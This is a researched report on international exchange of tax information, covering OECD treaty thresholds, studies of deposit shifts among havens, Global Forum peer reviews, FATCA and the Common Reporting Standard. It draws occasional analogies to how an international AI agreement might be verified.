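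Havens signed these treaties mainly with rich countries. The average OECD member signed six treaties of acceptable quality with havens between 2008 and mid-2011. Developing countries signed far fewer, although they needed the information too.

Havens could also reach twelve agreements by signing with one another. Thirteen havens could all do so with only 78 treaties, and no country with residents to tax would gain any information. The OECD said in June 2009 that a haven whose twelve agreements were all with other havens would not pass. But havens could still fill part of the twelve this way, and almost a third of the treaties they signed in 2009 were with other havens. The OECD responded in 2010 that the "vast majority" of the agreements were with countries that had an interest in the information. The 2009 share was lower than that suggests, but the OECD's claim covered a longer period and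 may have counted fewer places as havens.

The threshold also gave havens no reason to sign a thirteenth treaty. A haven with twelve was already off the list, and each new treaty risked driving away clients from the partner country. The OECD insisted that a haven which refused further agreements could not be fully compliant, but the pace of signing slowed considerably after 2010. If an AI agreement counted a host country's inspection treaties, the host could respond the same way by signing a dozen with states that have no AI developers.

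### Where the deposits went

In August 2009 France and Switzerland amended their tax treaty to allow the exchange of information on request. Some months later someone secretly taped one of the richest people in France discussing two undeclared Swiss accounts, worth $160 million, with her wealth manager. He thought it too risky to leave the money in Switzerland or bring it home, so he suggested Hong Kong, Singapore or Uruguay, none of which had agreed to exchange information with France. She brought the money back to France only after the press published the tapes.

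Johannesen and Zucman wanted to know whether other evaders were thinking the same way. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, collects figures on foreign deposits in 18 havens. It normally publishes only totals, but it gave them confidential quarterly figures for each pair of countries, such as French deposits in Switzerland, from the end of 2003 to mid-2011. These figures covered 13 havens, which held about 75 percent of the deposits in the 18. For the other five, including Hong Kong and Singapore, they had only a combined figure.

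Their basic equation is:

log(deposits) = α + β × treaty + pair effect + quarter effect + error

"Treaty" is 1 in quarters when the two countries have an agreement that allows information exchange, and 0 otherwise. The pair effect removes anything constant about the two countries, such as distance or a common language, and the quarter effect removes shocks common to all havens, such as the financial crisis. β measures the change in deposits after a treaty, compared with the change over the same period for pairs without one.

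Leaving out deposits held by one haven in another, they estimate β at −0.116, which means that deposits after a treaty were about 11 percent lower than they would otherwise have been. Most of the fall came two or more quarters after the signing, perhaps because treaties take three to five quarters to enter into force. When a haven made exchange possible by changing its own law under existing treaties, as Cyprus did in 2008, deposits did not react, possibly because few depositors noticed.

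Companies own some of these deposits and have no reason to care about exchange of bank information. Johannesen and Zucman assume that tax evaders own about half. If so, the 11 percent fall in total deposits came entirely from evaders, whose own deposits fell by about 22 percent. That is much more than sceptics of the treaties expected, but most evaders still left their deposits where they were.

The money that did move seems to have gone to other havens. When France signed a treaty with one haven, French deposits rose by about 1.2 percent in each haven that had no treaty with France, and did not rise in havens that had one. At that rate, six treaties, the OECD average, would raise deposits in each non-treaty haven by about 7 percent. The gains were concentrated in havens that also stayed out of the EU savings directive.

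The totals fit this account. Deposits in the 18 havens stayed at about $2.7 trillion from 2007 to 2011. Guernsey signed 19 acceptable treaties with non-haven countries and lost 15 percent of its deposits, while Cyprus signed two and gained 60 percent. Hong Kong, which the OECD had mentioned only in a footnote, gained more than any other haven. Residents' offshore deposits changed by about as much in OECD countries that signed many treaties as in those that signed few, so the treaties did not bring much money home. Johannesen and Zucman take this as support for a single agreement with all havens at once.

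### How far to trust the result

Two other explanations for a fall in deposits after a treaty do not fit the evidence. Past deposit growth did not predict which pairs of havens and countries signed, as it should have if havens had signed mainly with countries whose residents were already withdrawing their money. Deposits by foreign banks, which have nothing to do with personal tax evasion, did not fall, as they should have if the havens that signed had been losing business generally.

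The evidence for shifting is weaker than the evidence for the fall. When Johannesen and Zucman control for everything that changed from year to year in each saver's country and each haven, they still find that the treaties modestly reduce deposits, but they no longer detect any shifting. These controls absorb much real variation, so the test is severe. Hong Kong's growth may also owe something to new wealth in Asia. Shifting is still the most likely explanation, since the regressions, the totals and the French tapes all support it.

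The deposit data have three limits. They don't separate households from companies, so the share owned by evaders has to be assumed. They cover only bank deposits, although about 75 percent of foreigners' holdings in Switzerland were in shares and bonds. And they record only the nominal owner of an account, which may be a shell company.

The last problem is large, because almost a quarter of the deposits in havens, around $550 billion, belonged on paper to other havens. A shell company does not protect its owner against a request, since anti-money-laundering rules oblige the Swiss bank to know who is behind it. Johannesen and Zucman therefore checked whether Swiss deposits registered to havens fell when Switzerland signed treaties with countries like France, and found that they did. If French residents were the real owners of 10 percent of these deposits, a French treaty would have cut their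 holdings through shell companies by 45 percent. Nobody can observe the true share, so the 45 percent is uncertain, but the fall in deposits does suggest that the 11 percent understates the response.

Evaders might also have kept their money offshore and started to declare it. Switzerland published figures on this, because European depositors could avoid a Swiss withholding tax by disclosing their interest to their home tax office. In 2011 French residents earned 324 million francs in interest and declared 33 million. Declarations had been rising since 2006, but no faster for the 15 EU countries that had signed a new treaty with Switzerland than for the 12 that had not.

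More encouragingly, the OECD reported that rich countries collected an extra €14 billion in tax between 2009 and 2011 as account holders came forward. Johannesen and Zucman estimate that this corresponds to about $350 billion of disclosed assets, if people paid 5 percent of what they had hidden. Households probably held about $6 trillion offshore. Some account holders were also responding to the UBS prosecution, so the treaties explain only part of the increase.

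### Why a request rarely finds anyone

Most evaders could safely leave their money where it was because a treaty of this kind did little to expose them. A tax office can request information only about a particular taxpayer, as under the American agreement with the Bahamas, and must first use the means available at home, unless these would be disproportionately difficult. The OECD's rules forbid "fishing expeditions", such as asking for a list of all French residents with accounts in Geneva. The French tax office therefore needs evidence against a particular household before it can get the bank records, but those records are usually the best evidence of what the household has hidden.

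American figures show how little the tool had achieved. The GAO's *Tax Administration* (2011), a congressional watchdog's audit of the IRS, reports that the United States completed 894 requests to other countries from 2006 to 2010. That is about 180 a year, or two for each of the 90 jurisdictions with which it had an agreement by 2011. Johannesen and Zucman point out that a single Swiss bank, evidently UBS, admitted in 2008 to having more than 19,000 American clients with undeclared accounts. If the IRS had used all 894 requests on those clients, it would have reached fewer than one in twenty. UBS accepted a lower figure in its 2009 agreement with prosecutors, but even by that count the IRS would have reached fewer than one in ten.

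Foreign governments asked the United States for information more than four times as often as it asked them, and requests typically took 50 to 200 days. The IRS did not consistently record whether a request had succeeded, so nobody could say how many of the 894 had led to an evader being caught. The IRS also received about 2.1 million records a year from treaty partners, apparently through automatic exchange.

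A government seeking information about AI work in a foreign data centre would face the same difficulty. It would have to suspect a particular developer before it could send a request, and a developer hiding a training run would try to avoid suspicion.

### The OECD's defence

The OECD's defenders argue that even a small risk of discovery deters evasion. Suppose a depositor has $1 million earning 4 percent and saves 30 percent tax on the interest, or $12,000 a year. If discovery would cost $200,000, disclosing the account saves money on average once the yearly risk exceeds 6 percent. At 180 requests a year, a UBS client's risk would have been under 2 percent even if the IRS had asked only about UBS clients. On these numbers, requests alone would not deter a calculating evader.

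But a tax office that gets names from a whistleblower, or from a client who comes forward, can then use a treaty to request the records it needs in court. After 2008 depositors had good reason to fear that someone at their bank would talk, and the 22 percent fall suggests that many were afraid. The deterrence argument is therefore partly right, although an evader could avoid the risk by moving the account to a haven without a treaty, as the French wealth manager suggested.

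The other defence is that exchange on request was a first step. Most OECD members already exchanged some data automatically with one another, but in 2002 they had decided to ask the havens only for exchange on request, because even this was a "major step forward" for places that had shared nothing. *The G20 London Summit on Tax Haven Jurisdictions*, a paper from the G24 group of developing countries, calls the claim about the end of banking secrecy an overstatement, since the summit had not adopted automatic exchange. By 2012 the OECD's secretary-general was more cautious too, describing the achievements since London as impressive but accepting the need to do more (Gurría 2012, *Tackling Offshore Tax Evasion*).

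The treaties look better as a first step than as a way of catching evaders. Austria, Singapore, the Bahamas, Panama and several others changed their laws to meet the standard, and a government that has made one exception to bank secrecy will find it harder to call secrecy a matter of principle. The OECD also opened its multilateral convention on tax assistance to non-members, so a haven could accept many partners by signing once. But the G20 had used its strongest threat to enforce a test that a haven could pass in a few months. The 29 jurisdictions that had left the list by August 2010 no longer faced that threat, though their obligations to most of the world's tax offices had hardly changed.

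## Peer review by the Global Forum

Under the OECD's 2009 test, a haven could leave the grey list by signing twelve agreements, even if it never answered a request for information. The Global Forum started to review what happened after signing in 2010, a few months after havens and OECD members began to take part in the Forum on equal terms. Tax officials from some members examine the law and practice of another, and the Forum publishes a report with a rating.

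### How a review works

According to the OECD, the Forum's terms of reference divide the standard into ten elements in three groups. The first group, availability, requires somebody in the country to keep records of companies' owners, accounts and bank transactions. The second concerns the tax authority's power to get those records. The third concerns the exchange itself, including treaties, confidentiality and the speed of replies.

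Suppose the French tax office asks a small financial centre about a company there that a French resident seems to control. If the company never kept accounts, the centre has nothing to send. If a bank has the records but local law does not let the centre's tax office demand them for a foreign investigation, France gets nothing. If a complete answer takes three years, it may arrive too late for France to tax the income.

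A review has five main steps:

1. The country fills in a questionnaire about its laws, its treaties and the requests it received, usually over three years.
2. The Forum asks the country's exchange partners how quickly and how well it answered them.
3. The assessors, usually two officials from other members and one of the Forum's staff, study the laws and visit the country to question its authorities.
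4. For each element, they decide whether the legal framework is in place, in place but in need of improvement, or not in place. They then rate how it works in practice as compliant, largely compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant, and propose an overall rating on the same scale.
5. A group of members approves the report, and the full Forum adopts it. No single member can block adoption, so the country under review has no veto.

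This takes about a year, according to the OECD's *Schedule of Round 2 peer reviews* (2026). Since mid-2019 the Forum has split some reviews into two phases. In phase 1, assessors review the law from their desks. In phase 2, which can take place up to four years later, they review practice and make the visit. The split suits places such as Niue and Montserrat, which have dealt with too few requests for anyone to judge their practice.

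A country cannot use the split to put off its rating indefinitely. Jordan's phase 1 review in 2025 found that its tax authority could not get bank information in most cases. RegFollower (2025), a tax news service, reports that the Forum will rate Jordan non-compliant if the country does not improve its laws within two years.

### The real owners of companies

The second round of reviews, which began in 2016, added requirements on beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company, a trust or an account. Without such requirements, a haven could answer a question about a local company by naming its registered shareholder, which might be another shell company in Panama. Now the haven's authorities must be able to find the person behind both companies and give the name to a foreign tax office that asks, though they do not have to publish it.

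Countries mostly rely on two sources to find out who really owns a company or trust. Anti-money-laundering rules make banks and company agents identify the real owners of their customers, and company law can make firms record their owners or report them to a register. Either source can leave gaps. Eswatini relied only on its anti-money-laundering rules, which did not cover every kind of company and trust. Vanuatu still has trouble identifying nominee shareholders, who hold shares in their own name for somebody else. The assessors also found that many countries had passed good rules but did too little to check whether companies obeyed them.

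### The ratings and the follow-up

In July 2026 the Forum rated the Cook Islands, Namibia and Tanzania largely compliant. By then it had fully reviewed 135 jurisdictions in the second round, according to the OECD's *Cook Islands, Namibia and Tanzania receive positive ratings on transparency* (2026). It had rated 91 percent of them compliant or largely compliant, 6 percent partially compliant and 3 percent non-compliant.

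In November 2025, 88 percent of 129 jurisdictions had passing ratings. That share had risen partly because countries with poor ratings can ask for another review. Belize and Vanuatu both moved from partially to largely compliant in April 2026, three years after Belize's previous rating and seven years after Vanuatu's. Rich countries can fail too. International Tax Review's *Cyprus and Luxembourg fail compliance tests on information exchange, says OECD forum* reports that two EU members were among four jurisdictions that failed in the first round.

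The Forum decided in 2023 that it probably did not need a third full round, and in January 2025 it began a lighter process called enhanced monitoring. Each country reports what it has done about the recommendations it received, its exchange partners comment, and the Forum's staff analyse both. A panel of 11 experts considers the difficult cases. The group that approves the reviews then gives each recommendation a status.

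The Forum's first monitoring report, in December 2025, covered 25 jurisdictions, and the second, in June 2026, brought the total to 39. The OECD gives these results for their 217 recommendations:

| Status in June 2026 | Recommendations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Addressed, at least provisionally | 69 | 32% |
| In progress | 111 | 51% |
| Not addressed | 29 | 13% |
| No longer important enough to pursue | 8 | 4% |

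In December, countries had addressed 29 percent of the recommendations and were working on 54 percent, so the shares have hardly changed. The Forum combines these figures to report that countries have addressed or are addressing more than 80 percent, but a recommendation can count as "in progress" when a government has only put a draft law before parliament. Ten jurisdictions have made no material progress on seventeen recommendations that are more than three years old. Their governments must now submit a schedule and report every year.

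The partners' comments are a useful check on what governments claim about themselves. Of the 405 comments the Forum has analysed, 70 percent came from satisfied partners and 13 percent raised a problem, such as an office that nobody could reach. The other 17 percent concerned relationships in which nobody had yet made a request. The comments led the Forum to make new recommendations to Bermuda, the Cayman Islands, France and Ireland, according to the OECD's *Scope, methodology and cumulative progress in the first round* (2026). The Forum also found that Andorra, Bermuda and the Cayman Islands had fallen below standards they had previously met.

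Only a new in-depth review can improve a country's rating. Monitoring can lower a rating if a government persistently makes no progress, but the Forum has not yet lowered one this way.

### Vietnam's failure

Vietnam joined the Forum in 2020 and had enough experience with requests for a combined review of its law and practice. On 10 November 2025 the Forum published the result, an overall rating of non-compliant. The OECD's *Global Forum releases new peer reviews on transparency and exchange of information* (2025) was the official announcement. The assessors found that:

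- Vietnam did not adequately protect the confidentiality of information from other countries, and its replies were very late;
- its tax authority could not fully use its domestic powers to obtain information for a foreign government;
- it did not properly supervise the rules on ownership, accounting and bank records;
- its new rules on beneficial owners had flaws, and nobody had enforced them yet.

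The assessors found that most of Vietnam's many treaties met the standard, so it would probably have passed the 2009 test. The delays and weak confidentiality hurt its rating most, and counting treaties would not have revealed either problem.

On 17 February 2026 EU finance ministers put Vietnam on the EU's blacklist because, they said, it lacked "a rating of at least 'Largely Compliant'" (quoted in Bloomberg Tax's *EU Adds Vietnam to List of Tax Haven Countries*, 2026). Vietnam had left the grey list only a month earlier, after it met a different standard on reporting by multinationals.

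The listing probably cost Vietnam little directly. It mainly threatened future costs for European companies doing business there. Under Germany's law on tax havens, German firms could have faced a 15 percent withholding tax on some payments and lost the right to deduct ordinary business expenses. Duane Morris' *Vietnam Removed From EU Tax Blacklist* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, explains that these penalties never applied because Vietnam was on the list for only eight months.

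Báo Mới's *EU đưa Việt Nam ra khỏi danh sách* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, quotes an official at Vietnam's embassy in Paris as saying that the finance ministry began work as soon as it received the EU's assessment in mid-February. The tax authority cleared its backlog of cases and worked on the beneficial ownership rules. A deputy finance minister met the OECD's deputy secretary-general in Paris on 7 July. Two weeks later the Forum's staff spent five days in Vietnam preparing it for another review. The OECD's *Global Forum supports Viet Nam in strengthening its framework* (2026) reports that Vietnam adopted two reforms on beneficial ownership. The EU helped pay for this assistance while Vietnam was still on its blacklist.

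On 9 October 2026 EU ministers moved Vietnam to the grey list, where it is waiting for the new review with its rating still non-compliant. The EU rewarded Vietnam for its reforms and for agreeing to another review, before anyone had tested whether it now answers requests on time.

### Why the rating matters to governments

The Forum cannot fine a member or restrict its trade. Reviewers might also go easy on one another, because their own countries will be reviewed too. Exchange partners have more reason to be critical, especially if their tax offices have waited two years for an answer. But a critical report alone does a government little harm.

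The consequences of a poor rating come from others who make a good rating a condition. The EU's blacklist is the clearest example, and KPMG's *OECD* (2026) notes that the EU group that prepares the list also considers the Forum's recommendations. Belize left the EU's grey list in October 2026 because of its new rating. Vietnam may also have been responding to the EU, because the official in Paris dates the ministry's push from the EU's assessment, not from the Forum's report three months earlier. He may have simplified, however, since Vietnam had already amended its laws on tax administration and companies during the review, according to Báo Quốc Tế's *Vietnam reaffirms tax transparency, values cooperation with OECD*.

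Gabon signed the multilateral convention on tax assistance in 2014 but never brought it into force, so 140 potential partners cannot send it requests. OECD (2026) reports that its rating on this part of the standard fell from compliant in 2016 to non-compliant in April 2026, when its overall rating was also non-compliant. Yet Gabon was on neither EU list in October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes updated* (2026). It is too early to say that Gabon will ignore its rating, but it has less reason to hurry than Vietnam had. A good rating does not always get a country off the EU's blacklist either, because the list also depends on other criteria. Vanuatu has been rated largely compliant since April and is still on it.

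An AI agreement could copy the Forum's procedure fairly easily, but it would still need a large market or a supplier of chips to make trade depend on the rating. The partners' comments would be harder to copy, because a government that never learned of a forbidden training run abroad could not complain about it.

### Does a pass mean much?

Critics object that the ratings measure laws and procedures rather than evasion. This is true of phase 1 and only partly true of the overall rating, which also depends on whether a country answers its partners' requests for information. But assessors can only judge how a country handles the requests it receives. OECD (2025) reports that countries made requests about at least 32,000 taxpayers in 2024. In the same year, tax authorities automatically exchanged data on 171 million accounts, so the ratings cannot reflect how most foreign clients behave.

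Nearly every country passes. This may be because countries reform until they pass, as Belize and Vanuatu did, in which case the high pass rate is a sign of success. It may also be because the pass mark is low. Belize's review supports both explanations. Belize hired more staff to deal with requests and served most of its partners better, but in many cases it still could not supply complete accounting records. Tanzania has few treaties, so it had handled few requests when it passed.

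The pass mark seems low. The 81 jurisdictions in the first monitoring group received 657 recommendations for significant defects, about eight each, although most jurisdictions pass. Once a country is largely compliant, the EU has no reason to penalise it over its rating, so the country may put off fixing its remaining defects. The old treaty count had the same weakness. A country's recommendations are therefore more informative than its rating.

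### The revenue figures

The Forum's main evidence that its work reduces evasion is the extra revenue its members have identified. It reports at least €135 billion in additional tax, interest and penalties since 2009, including €48 billion in developing countries. The total includes revenue identified through exchange of information, voluntary disclosure programmes and offshore investigations.

This is a broad way to count. Suppose a German saver read about the UBS prosecution, feared that his own bank would be next and declared his account. His back taxes could be part of the total even though no country had sent a request about him. Revenue can also be identified without being collected. The OECD's *Global Forum on Transparency and Exchange of Information for Tax Purposes* (2025) describes the same €135 billion as revenue that these measures "generated", which is a stronger claim. Nobody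 knows how much of it governments would have found without the Forum, and the figures do not separate the effect of the reviews from that of the treaties.

Over some 16 years, €135 billion averages about €8 billion a year across more than 170 members. The 2024 figure was lower, at €4 billion, most of it in developing countries (RegFollower, 2026). This could mean that less hidden money is left, or that the evaders who were easiest to frighten came forward first.

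Asian members identified €1.9 billion in 2024. RegFollower attributes €1.7 billion of that to requests and offshore investigations, and only about €200 million to automatic exchange and related disclosures. Some of the investigations may have needed no foreign help, so the share due to requests is uncertain. Still, the split suggests that requests can raise a lot of money even though they concern few taxpayers.

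## Automatic exchange of account information

Under automatic exchange, banks report all their foreign customers to the local tax authority every year, and that authority passes the data to the customers' home countries. A tax office can therefore get records on people it does not already suspect, which it cannot do by request. In 2002 the OECD's members decided not to ask the havens for automatic exchange, but in 2014 they made it the standard for everyone, largely because of an American law aimed at foreign banks.

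### The American law of 2010

Congress passed the Foreign Account Tax Compliance Act (FATCA) in March 2010, a year after UBS settled with U.S. prosecutors. The law requires foreign banks, brokers and funds to find their American customers and report their balances and income to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) every year. An institution that refuses loses 30 percent of the interest and dividends it receives from the United States.

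The deduction covers money that the institution receives for all its customers, so having mostly Brazilian customers doesn't exempt a bank. It also can't avoid the deduction by holding its American shares through another bank that complies, because that bank must deduct the 30 percent before passing the money on.

Suppose a bank in a small financial centre holds $1 billion of American shares and bonds for customers from many countries, and these pay 3 percent a year. The bank receives $30 million a year and would lose $9 million of it if it refused to report its American customers. Suppose those customers keep $100 million there and pay 1 percent a year in fees. If the bank reports them and they all leave, it loses $1 million a year. Refusing would make sense only for a bank that held very few American securities or earned most of its income from American tax evaders.

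Many banks wanted to avoid FATCA's penalties by complying, but secrecy or data protection laws at home prohibited them from sending customers' records to a foreign government. Only their own governments could change those laws, so the banks that had been the strongest defenders of secrecy had a reason to lobby against it.

The US Treasury made compliance easier by offering agreements between governments. Under the most common version, banks report to their own tax authority, which forwards the data to the IRS, and the country's banks do not face the 30 percent deduction as long as the arrangement works. Switzerland chose a version in which banks report directly to the IRS. More than 100 governments eventually signed, and many had done so or agreed on terms before the deduction took effect in July 2014.

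FATCA also dealt with the havens' fear of going first. A bank that reported its American customers had little reason to fear losing them to a competitor, because almost every competitor with American investments faced the same threat. In 2009 the G20 had threatened governments with sanctions, which each could escape by signing twelve treaties, whereas FATCA applies to each bank every year.

De Simone, Lester and Markle's *Transparency and Tax Evasion* (2020) looked for FATCA's effect in the American stock market, since some Americans had used foreign accounts to buy shares at home without declaring the income. Investment in American shares from tax havens fell by an average of between $7.8 billion and $15.3 billion after FATCA. But the IRS made poor use of the data. In 2022 the US Treasury's inspector general for tax reported that the IRS had spent $574 million on FATCA and could document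 only about $14 million in revenue from enforcing it. The $14 million understates what the law achieved, since the inspector general could not count people who started to declare their income because they expected their bank to report it.

### From American customers to everyone's

Once a bank had searched its files for Americans, it could search them for French residents at modest extra cost. France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Britain had negotiated the model agreement with the US Treasury, and in April 2013 they announced they would exchange the same kind of data with one another.

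EU law added to the pressure on Luxembourg and Austria. Under a 2011 directive, a member state that cooperates more closely with a country outside the EU can't refuse the same cooperation to another member that asks for it. If Luxembourg's banks reported Americans' accounts to Washington, France could ask for the same reporting on French residents. Luxembourg announced in April 2013 that it would give up its exemption from automatic exchange.

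The OECD published the Common Reporting Standard (CRS) in 2014, at the G20's request. According to the OECD's *Automatic exchange of information ratings*, the Global Forum asked all its members to start exchanging by 2017 or 2018, except developing countries without a financial centre. It left these out because they lacked capacity and were less likely to gain an advantage over other centres by not taking part. Ninety-nine jurisdictions met this request.

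The common deadline was the closest the campaign came to the single agreement with all the havens that Elsayyad and Konrad had recommended. Exchange was also much simpler to arrange than under the 2009 treaties, because a government could sign one multilateral agreement instead of dozens of bilateral ones. Two governments must still accept each other as partners before they exchange data.

According to The Block's *Switzerland approves 57 jurisdictions for crypto data exchange from 2028* (2026), the Swiss government consulted on sharing account data with eight more countries, including Cameroon, Senegal and Mongolia, and has approved Armenia and Rwanda, starting in 2028. It will first check that each partner keeps the data confidential and secure, which the Swiss cantons made a condition of their support. The caution is reasonable, because a dishonest official could sell a list of rich residents'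 foreign accounts to kidnappers, but the countries that wait longest are often poorer ones with the fewest other ways to find money their residents hold abroad.

The CRS has no equivalent of the 30 percent deduction. Each government has to make its own banks comply, and governments that neglect this face pressure from the Global Forum's reviews and from lists such as the EU's.

### How the standard works

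Each year's exchange involves five steps:

1. **Institutions.** Banks, brokers, investment funds and some insurers have to report. The standard covers most bank deposits, securities that an institution holds for a customer, life insurance contracts and financial investments.
2. **Residence.** A new customer signs a form stating where he or she is resident for tax purposes and gives a tax number. The bank must compare this with the other documents it has collected. For accounts that already existed when the rules began, the bank looks through its records for signs of foreign residence, such as an address, a telephone number or a standing order to an account abroad. For individuals with more than $1 million, it must also search its paper files and ask the customer's own banker.
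3. **Companies.** If the customer is a company that mainly earns investment income, the bank has to identify the people who control it and report those who live abroad. It doesn't look behind an ordinary trading company.
4. **Data.** The bank reports the customer's name, address, country of residence, tax number and date of birth, the account number, the balance at the end of the year and the income. For a securities account, this includes dividends and the proceeds of sales.
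5. **Exchange.** The local tax authority collects the reports, sorts them by country and sends them to its partners by 30 September of the following year. Each partner then tries to match the data to its own taxpayers.

The third step closes the loophole that UBS's clients had used, because the bank now has to report the client behind the Panamanian company.

Matching account records to taxpayers used to be a weak point, because a name and a misspelt address may fit several people or no one. The OECD's *Peer reviews of the effectiveness of implementation of the AEOI Standard* (2025) reports that nearly all records now include a date of birth and that three-quarters of jurisdictions have got better at collecting tax numbers.

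By late 2025, 116 jurisdictions were exchanging data, and 13 more had promised to start by 2028, according to the OECD's *International community meets in New Delhi to reflect on latest advances* (2025). The United States doesn't take part. The 171 million accounts in the 2024 exchange held almost €13 trillion, an average of about €76,000, so most probably belong to people such as migrants and cross-border workers.

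Developing countries that take part receive far more data than they send. Bloomberg Government's *OECD Sees 43% Jump in Developing Countries' Tax Info Requests* (2026) reports that in 2024 they sent data on 21 million accounts worth €440 billion and received data on 53 million worth €2.7 trillion. The benefits are uneven, though. In 2025, according to RegFollower, Asian tax authorities received information on 76 million accounts and Latin American authorities on about 5 million.

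### A million euros abroad

If a French resident has €1 million in an undeclared Swiss bank account that earns 4 percent, her income from it is €40,000 a year. At a tax rate of 30 percent, she evades €12,000 in tax each year.

| | Bank secrecy | Exchange on request | CRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank does | Keeps her name secret | Hands over her records if the Swiss authorities ask for them | Reports her every year |
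| What France needs first | A leak or a confession | A reason to suspect her | A correct record of her residence |
| What France receives | Nothing | Records for the years it asked about | Her name, tax number, balance and €40,000 of income |
| Her yearly risk of discovery | Close to zero | Low, probably under 2 percent | High |

Under the CRS, the bank would have classed her account as large and searched its files, where it would have found her French address. By the end of September, the French tax office would have received the previous year's figures. A computer could then have compared them with her tax return, found no foreign income and flagged her case.

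French law allows the tax office to go back ten years for an undeclared foreign account and add 80 percent to the tax. A taxpayer who evaded €12,000 a year for ten years could owe €120,000 in tax and a €96,000 surcharge, or €216,000 before interest and fines. Evasion would be worthwhile only if her yearly risk of discovery were below about 5.6 percent. A working system of automatic exchange raises the risk far above that level.

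A French taxpayer would not avoid reporting by moving her account to Singapore or Jersey, since banks there report to France too. Putting it in the name of a Panamanian shell company would not help either, provided that the bank identified her as the person in control. But France would not receive account information if she used the money to buy a flat in London or convinced the bank that she lived in Dubai.

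### What happened to deposits

Several studies of automatic exchange have used much the same method as Johannesen and Zucman, with the same Bank for International Settlements data on cross-border deposits.

| Study | Policy | Change in foreigners' deposits in havens |
|---|---|---|
| Casi, Spengel and Stage (2020) | First responses to the CRS | −11.5% |
| O'Reilly, Parra Ramirez and Stemmer (2019) | Start of CRS exchanges in 2017 and 2018 | −22% |
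| Beer, Coelho and Leduc (2019) | Automatic exchange generally, 1995–2018 | −25% |

*Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard*, by Casi, Spengel and Stage, found that deposits changed more when a haven passed its CRS law than when it agreed to exchange data with a particular country. Depositors apparently moved their money in anticipation of the law. The paper's estimate may be the lowest because it measures an early reaction. The paper also found signs that the United States was becoming an attractive place for the money that left.

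O'Reilly and his co-authors worked for the OECD, which had an interest in showing that its standard worked, but their estimate is close to the one in *Hidden Treasures*, an International Monetary Fund working paper by Beer, Coelho and Leduc. The IMF paper found no significant effect from exchange on request, whereas Johannesen and Zucman had found a modest one. Menkhoff and Miethe's *Tax Evasion in New Disguise?* (2019) may explain the difference. It found that deposits fell after the earlier treaties on exchange on request, but that the effect faded as evaders adapted. Automatic exchange then reduced deposits again.

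If evaders own half the deposits, as Johannesen and Zucman assumed, a 22 percent fall means that evaders withdrew 44 percent of theirs. The true share is unknown and has probably shrunk since 2009, so the remaining evaders may have withdrawn a larger share of their deposits.

The deposit studies can't show where the money went or whether its owners now pay tax. A Dane who closes a Swiss account may bring the money home, spend it or buy a house in Spain, and one who keeps the account but starts declaring it doesn't change the deposit figures. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (2024), by Boas, Johannesen, Kreiner and two colleagues, therefore used Danish tax records, which follow individual taxpayers. It found that people brought money home and declared more foreign income, and concluded that automatic exchange had eliminated most offshore evasion by Danes. Denmark has an efficient tax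 administration and collects extensive data on its residents, so the effect is probably smaller in countries that struggle to match the records to taxpayers.

The OECD also credits the standard with a 20 percent fall in financial investments held in international financial centres, which is in line with the deposit studies. It counts the €135 billion in extra revenue from when governments committed to automatic exchange, in 2014 or later. But the OECD's *Global Forum's tax transparency capacity building programme reaches new heights in 2025* counts the same sum from 2009, so some of the money probably came in before the standard existed.

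### The share that remains untaxed

The EU Tax Observatory's *Global Tax Evasion Report 2024* estimates that about a quarter of offshore financial wealth still escapes tax, compared with more than 90 percent before the reforms. The Observatory's 2026 figure for offshore wealth is 7 percent of world GDP, so the untaxed quarter would be a little under 2 percent.

Total offshore wealth is estimated from gaps in countries' investment statistics, and the untaxed share depends on further assumptions about how many banks comply and how often owners get around the rules. That share could reasonably be put at 15 or 40 percent. Any figure in that range would still be a very large fall from the old one, and the deposit and Danish studies also indicate a fall.

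The same estimate implies that most wealthy people with offshore accounts have kept them and now pay tax on the income. The havens have lost less business than they feared in 2002, when bank secrecy seemed to be the main thing they sold. Some customers evidently wanted foreign investments, a stable currency or professional management.

### False residence, property and crypto-assets

The system sends data to the country where the customer claims to live, so a false claim can send the report to the wrong country. Some countries sell citizenship or residence permits to foreigners who invest there, often without requiring them to move. A French resident could show such a permit to a bank and not mention that she still lives in Lyon. The bank would then send her account information to a country that doesn't tax her income.

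Langenmayr and Zyska's *Escaping the Exchange of Information* (2023) tested whether people buy citizenship to avoid having their accounts reported. It found that deposits in tax havens that appear to come from a country rise after that country starts selling passports, as expected if people do this. The evidence is indirect, since some buyers really move and take their money with them. In 2018 the OECD published a list of schemes it considered risky and told banks to ask people who had used them more questions, such as where they had filed their last tax return. A reporting system for rented computing power would face a similar problem if a developer registered in a country that raised no concern.

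Property is the largest legal gap, since the CRS covers bank accounts but not houses. De Simone, Lester and Markle found that Americans put more money into homes and art after FATCA. In *Will We Ever Be Able to Track Offshore Wealth?* (2022), Bomare and Le Guern Herry studied British properties owned through foreign companies and found that purchases linked to countries that had joined the CRS increased after the standard was announced. They estimate that about a quarter of the money that left havens because of the CRS went into property.

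A new agreement will cover part of this gap. Mondaq's *OECD To Extend Automatic Exchange Of Information On Overseas Real Estate* reports that 26 jurisdictions will share data on the ownership, value, sales and rental income of overseas property, starting in 2029. In a joint statement published in Reporter.gr's *Ακίνητα*, the participating governments acknowledge that no mechanism yet exists for exchanging information on property.

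The agreement covers only "readily available" data, so a government without a register of who owns its land has little to send. The 26 include France, Germany, Britain and Spain, where many foreigners own homes, but not the United States, Switzerland or the United Arab Emirates. For purchases through companies, which Bomare and Le Guern Herry studied, land registers often record only the company's name, so the agreement's effect will depend on how well countries know the companies' real owners.

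Crypto-assets raised another difficulty, because an investor can buy and hold them without a bank. The OECD and the G20 developed the Crypto-Asset Reporting Framework (CARF) in 2022 and completed it in June 2023. It requires crypto exchanges and brokers to establish where their customers live, much as banks do, and to report those customers' transactions. By November 2025, 75 jurisdictions had committed to it and 53 had signed the agreement to exchange the data, according to The Block. One more has joined since. The first exchanges are due in 2027.

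Switzerland plans to start a year later and has approved 57 possible partners, including every EU member and Britain. It will check that each partner complies with the framework before sending data. In the meantime, an investor can move to an exchange in a country that hasn't joined, just as depositors once moved to havens without a treaty. Even when fully in force, the framework will depend on companies to report transactions. If someone holds crypto-assets in a private wallet and trades directly with others, no company reports the trades, although the exchange that sold the assets must report their transfer to an outside wallet.

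The OECD also revised the CRS in 2023 to cover electronic money and investments linked to crypto-assets. About 80 jurisdictions have joined the revised standard, and most plan to exchange data under it from 2027, according to Dnews' *Πιτσιλής* (2026).
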